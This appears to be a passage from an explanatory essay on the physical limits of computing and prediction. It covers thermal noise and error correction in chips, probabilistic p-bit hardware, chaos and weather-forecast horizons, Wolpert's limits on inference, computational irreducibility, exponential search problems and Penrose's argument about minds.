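Going from 150 errors per second to one every two years takes only 59 per cent more energy, because the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would need barriers another 11.5 kT higher to make errors as rare across the whole site.

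Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. A gate uses at least 10^-16 joule per switch, about 24,000 kT, so thermal noise practically never flips it. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, a 2026 paper on memory circuits, attributes most of the gap between real erasure and the Landauer limit to the heat from discharging the capacitors that hold the bits. Chips also use more energy because transistors differ. Markov explains that the thinnest insulating layers are only a few atoms thick, so a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves. Manufacturers run chips well above the voltage at which transistors switch to keep even the worst ones reliable and fast. Circuits that operate close to that voltage may use a hundredth of the energy, but they are slower.

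The extra energy makes results exactly reproducible, which Markov lists among the reasons companies can justify their huge investments in leading chips. Analog computers, which represent numbers as continuously varying voltages, have trouble with long calculations because small errors accumulate. A digital gate pushes every signal back to 0 or 1, so an error too small to flip a bit disappears at the next step.

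### Correcting errors instead of preventing them

Engineers can also let errors happen and repair them afterwards. In 1956, John von Neumann showed that a machine can compute reliably with unreliable parts if each part fails rarely enough. The simplest method is to do every operation three times and take a majority vote. If each result is wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability about 3p², because at least two of the three results have to be wrong.

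If each of the three copies has an error rate of one in 10^9, the vote fails about three times in 10^18. The copies need barriers of 21 kT each, or 62 kT in total. A single switch with a 40 kT barrier would be equally reliable. Raising the barrier therefore takes less energy than voting to protect against thermal noise, even before counting the energy of the circuit that compares the copies.

Error correction works better for memory. Eight check bits can protect 64 bits of data against any single flip, so a word is lost only if two of its 72 bits flip. If each bit flips with a probability of one in 10^10, this happens about 2.6 times in 10^17. The 72 barriers need a total of about 1,660 kT, whereas 64 unprotected bits would need about 2,710 kT to be as safe. That is a 39 per cent reduction, before counting the energy needed to calculate and check the extra bits. These codes also help against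 errors from cosmic rays and faulty parts, which a slightly higher barrier would not prevent.

### Chips that make use of noise

Many AI programs need randomness. A language model, for example, picks each next word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress noise, then uses more to calculate numbers that only look random. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA A100 produced 3.56 billion random numbers per joule under favourable conditions. Each number therefore took about as much energy as 220 16-bit operations at the chip's peak efficiency.

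Probabilistic computers are built for such work. Their basic unit is the p-bit, which keeps fluctuating between two values, +1 and −1. Its next value is

m = sgn(tanh(I) + r)

where sgn takes the sign of the result, r is a random number between −1 and 1, and I is the combined influence of the neighbouring p-bits. If I is 0, both values are equally likely. If I is 1, the p-bit takes the value +1 about 88 per cent of the time. To solve a problem, a user sets the connections so that good solutions satisfy as many of them as possible. The network then wanders among its possible states and visits good solutions most often.

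The largest such machine described so far has a million p-bits. Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, spread them over 18 FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire. They compared the machine with an NVIDIA graphics chip on spin glasses, a standard test problem in which many connections conflict. The graphics chip used 5.8 kilojoules to reach a solution of a given quality, and the p-bits used 1.1 to 1.6 kilojoules. On a smaller problem, the p-bits used anywhere from somewhat more energy than the graphics chip to 64 times less, depending on how fast they ran.

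| Device | Energy saving against a digital chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million p-bits on 18 FPGAs | 3.6 to 5.1 times | Working machine |
| 50,653 p-bits on 6 FPGAs | 0.7 to 64 times | Working machine |
| The same 50,653 p-bits on dedicated chips | 24,000 times | Projection |
| Extropic's design for generating simple images | about 10,000 times | The company's own analysis |
| Noise-driven computer that recognises handwritten digits | more than 10 million times | Theoretical estimate |

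The measured savings are much smaller than the projected ones, and they are also uncertain. Aadit and colleagues measured the power of the graphics chip but took the power of the FPGAs from design reports. They also cite specialised programs that run four to seven times faster on graphics chips than theirs did, which could cancel the saving at a million p-bits. Those programs work only on regular grids with connections of equal strength, but the test problem was such a grid. However, more than half of the FPGAs' power went into keeping them switched on, and dedicated chips could avoid much of that.

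The machine's random numbers come from an ordinary digital formula, not physical noise. Its advantage comes largely from storing the connection strengths next to the circuits that use them, instead of fetching them from a distant memory. Physical noise could add to that advantage. *Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025) projects that a p-bit made from a tiny unstable magnet would need about 10,000 times fewer transistors than a good digital random-number generator.

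The two largest claims from outside the Santa Barbara group rest on calculations. One is in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), by Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, who work for Extropic, a company developing such chips. The other is in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025), which estimates that a noise-driven device, if built, could recognise a digit using about 100,000 kT of energy, no more than a present gate uses in a few switches. Programming is a further obstacle. According to *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), most existing methods handle only problems that fit the hardware directly. The paper proposes building larger programs from steps in which some p-bits stay fixed while the others settle around them.

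Generating random numbers with less energy would barely reduce the energy that today's language models use. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each word and needs one random number to choose it, so generating that number takes roughly a billionth of the energy. To save more, developers would have to replace the multiplications too, which means designing different models.

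### Why a deterministic world can be unpredictable

A deterministic chip repeats its results because engineers made it insensitive to small disturbances. Much of nature is the opposite. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states follow the same laws but soon lead to completely different outcomes. The difference between them grows exponentially at first:

error after time t = ε × e^(λt)

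Here ε is the initial error, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at the time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

The forecast horizon, the time until the error reaches the tolerance, depends only on the logarithm of the initial error. Halving the initial error therefore adds (ln 2)/λ to the horizon, which is the time an error takes to double. If errors double every day and the initial error is a hundredth of the tolerance, the forecast is good for 6.6 days. Halving the initial error extends it to 7.6 days, and halving it again extends it to 8.6.

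Suppose weather forecasters halve the initial error by making their grid twice as fine. The computer then has to calculate eight times as many blocks of air for twice as many time steps, so the work grows 16-fold. The next table assumes that errors double every day.

| Growth in computing power | Time needed at Moore's pace | Gain in forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 16× | 8 years | 1 day |
| 1,000× | 20 years | 2.5 days |
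| 1 million× | 40 years | 5 days |
| 1 billion× | 60 years | 7.5 days |

Exponential growth in computing power therefore yields only linear growth in foresight. Even Kurzweil's billionfold increase would add about a week.

Actual progress has been similar. Peter Bauer and colleagues reported in 2015 that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day per decade. Forecasters' computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year, or 16-fold in just under seven years, which should have added 1.5 days per decade. The rough agreement may be partly luck, because satellites and better methods also improved forecasts, and a finer grid doesn't automatically give a more accurate starting state.

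Physical determinism may be false. In the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays. Other interpretations are deterministic, but they don't make the moment of decay predictable. The dispute hardly matters to forecasters, because chaos would make their forecasts fail in either case.

### Testing the two-week limit

The horizon formula may be too generous, since it lets forecasters extend the horizon as far as they like by shrinking the initial error. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this is impossible in the atmosphere. Errors in small features such as gusts grow much faster than errors in storm systems, and they spread upwards to larger scales. Each refinement of the observations then gains less time than the last. Suppose that the first halving of the smallest observed scale adds five days, and that each later one adds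 63 per cent as much as the one before, the ratio in simple models of turbulence:

5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … = about 13.5 days

The total stays below two weeks no matter how fine the observations are. The speed-doubling argument for a singularity uses the same kind of series, but there the series favours rapid progress.

The two-week limit on weather forecasting is famous but not firmly established. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early model errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

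Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were no larger than the usual uncertainty in weather observations, but they cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 forecasts with more precise arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill remained detectable at 33 days.

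The method needs to know the outcome in advance, so these are not real forecasts. The adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

They conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least a month, and that small disturbances may affect it only weakly. But the procedure used the later weather to find its starting state, so another explanation is possible. If a chance disturbance in the second week changed the weather, the procedure could have found a starting state that happens to lead to the same result without describing the first day more accurately. A convincing test would have to find the better starting state before the weather happens.

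### Laplace's demon

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object at one moment. If it could also analyse all these data, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. This being is now called Laplace's demon. Chaos doesn't limit its predictions, because it knows the initial state exactly, and Laplace gave it unlimited computing power.

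But Laplace described the demon as if it stood outside the universe. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 2008 that no device inside a universe can infer everything about it. In his proof, a device is anything that a user can set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the world. Suppose the question is, "Will your answer be no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. Since the device is part of the universe, its answer is too, so there is at least one question about the universe that the device can't answer correctly.

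The proof holds whether or not the universe is deterministic, and it doesn't depend on chaos, speed or memory, so more computing power doesn't help. But the question is contrived, and failing to answer it would not stop a machine from predicting eclipses or wars.

A second, more practical result of Wolpert's is that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if users can set them up independently. If the first were set to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, no pair of answers would satisfy both settings. Two rivals, such as trading programs in the same market, therefore can't both foresee everything the other will do, however intelligent they become.

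### Processes without shortcuts

Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon through every orbit in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes allow no such shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their outcome with substantially less work than it takes to run them step by step.

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Although the rule is simple, the middle cell's sequence of colours looks random when the row starts with a single black cell. Finding that cell's colour after n steps by direct calculation takes about n² cell updates, so going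 twice as far takes four times as much computing. Wolfram suspects that no method is much faster, but nobody had proved this when he offered prizes for answers to such questions in 2019.

An irreducible process would limit even a perfect observer. A computer could predict it only by running through its steps faster than the process does. That is possible for a slow process such as the growth of a city, if a simplified description is good enough. A computer could not do this for every atom in a gas, because it is made of atoms too and would need more of them than the gas contains.

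A process can be irreducible in its details but still predictable in outline. Nobody can follow all the air molecules in a tyre, but a simple formula gives the pressure. In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that this is true of some of Wolfram's own examples. When they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and ignored some of the detail, many rules that seemed irreducible turned into simpler ones whose behaviour they could predict.

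### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some problems take too long to solve even though nothing about them is uncertain. Suppose a planner has to make n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best combination is to check every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so each additional choice doubles the work. A computer twice as fast can handle just one more choice in the same time.

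| Computer | Checks per second | Choices it can handle in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 10^15 | 74 |
| The world's electricity, at the ceiling for today's chip technology | 10^27 | 114 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer at the limit of physics | 5 × 10^50 | 193 |

These figures are overestimates, because they count a whole check as one operation. Even if each of the 10^120 bits that Krauss and Starkman allow for all future computing were enough for one check, the limit would be 398 choices. A quantum computer could use a search method that needs only about 2^(n/2) steps, so each doubling of speed would add two choices instead of one.

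Walsh counts this among his arguments against a singularity. Exponentially better hardware brings only linear progress on problems of this kind, and less on problems where the computation required grows even faster. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve them in every case. The best-known is determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

He also gives the standard reply that these results usually describe the worst case, and that real problems often have a structure that good rules of thumb can exploit. For example, Aadit and colleagues used a p-bit machine to divide 20,000 connected points into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. There are 2^20,000 ways to do this, far too many to check, but the machine found the best division, which an exact method had already confirmed, in 14 per cent of its attempts. The points formed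 a regular grid, which is easier than the worst case.

Mathematicians haven't ruled out a fast general method for many of the problems that seem to need exponential time, although most doubt that one exists. Walsh's argument is strongest when a problem requires a guaranteed best answer, which a machine doesn't need in order to design good chips or medicines.

### Approximating, measuring and steering

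Weather models show how much approximation can achieve. Earlier researchers estimated that learning to forecast from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, but today's machine-learning models do it with about 40. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason is that the records are averaged, so they contain few of the small, fast motions that make errors grow. A model therefore learns how these motions usually affect the large ones without simulating them.

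In a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a model trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables had about a seventh of the forecast error of a model trained on everything. Errors in its forecasts also grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days.

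Better forecasts can therefore come from a better choice of what to ignore, without more computing power. However, because of the approximation, the models no longer reproduce how errors grow in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail is one reason the models struggle with extremes that have no precedent in their data.

Better sensors can reduce the initial error directly, but their benefit is logarithmic too. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues that cutting the initial error to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. A second tenfold cut would add no more time than the first, and would add less if Lorenz was right.

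Someone who can influence a system often doesn't need to predict it far ahead. A cyclist can't calculate every wobble of the next minute but stays upright by correcting each one as it begins. If a deviation doubles every day and a controller measures and corrects it every hour, it grows by only 3 per cent between corrections, and the controller can keep correcting it for years. Control theorists have proved that the controller needs at least one bit of information per doubling time for each direction in which a simple system is unstable. The information needed for control therefore grows in proportion to time, whereas the initial accuracy needed for a forecast grows exponentially with time.

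Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has large effects later. In the early 1980s, NASA used this sensitivity to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, past the Moon and on to a comet with very little fuel. But steering requires a way to act on the system, and the corrections have to arrive in time. Nobody has a way to steer the world's weather. A very intelligent machine could still gain a great deal of influence by reacting quickly and often, without foreseeing the distant future.

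### Whether a mind has to be deterministic

Neither randomness nor chaos in the brain would stop a digital chip from running a mind, even though the chip follows fixed rules. If thinking depends on noise in nerve cells, a program can add random numbers, or a p-bit can supply physical noise. Chaos would soon make a simulated brain's thoughts differ from the original's, but the original's thoughts would also have changed if a single molecule had moved differently.

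The physicist Roger Penrose makes a stronger objection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. He argues that thinking includes steps that no computer program can carry out, whether or not it uses random numbers. His main evidence is Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose believes that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds can't be following rules of this kind. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that these steps depend on an unknown quantum process in tiny tubes inside nerve cells.

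Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent rules, and people can recognise the unprovable statement as true only if they know the rules are consistent. Mathematicians make mistakes and have no proof that their own reasoning is consistent, so they may be in the same position as the machine. The physical proposal has problems too. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states it needs would break down in the warm brain within about 10^-13 seconds, while nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. If Penrose were right, no number of Moore's law doublings would let an ordinary chip reproduce a human mind, though machines could still surpass people at everything programs can do.
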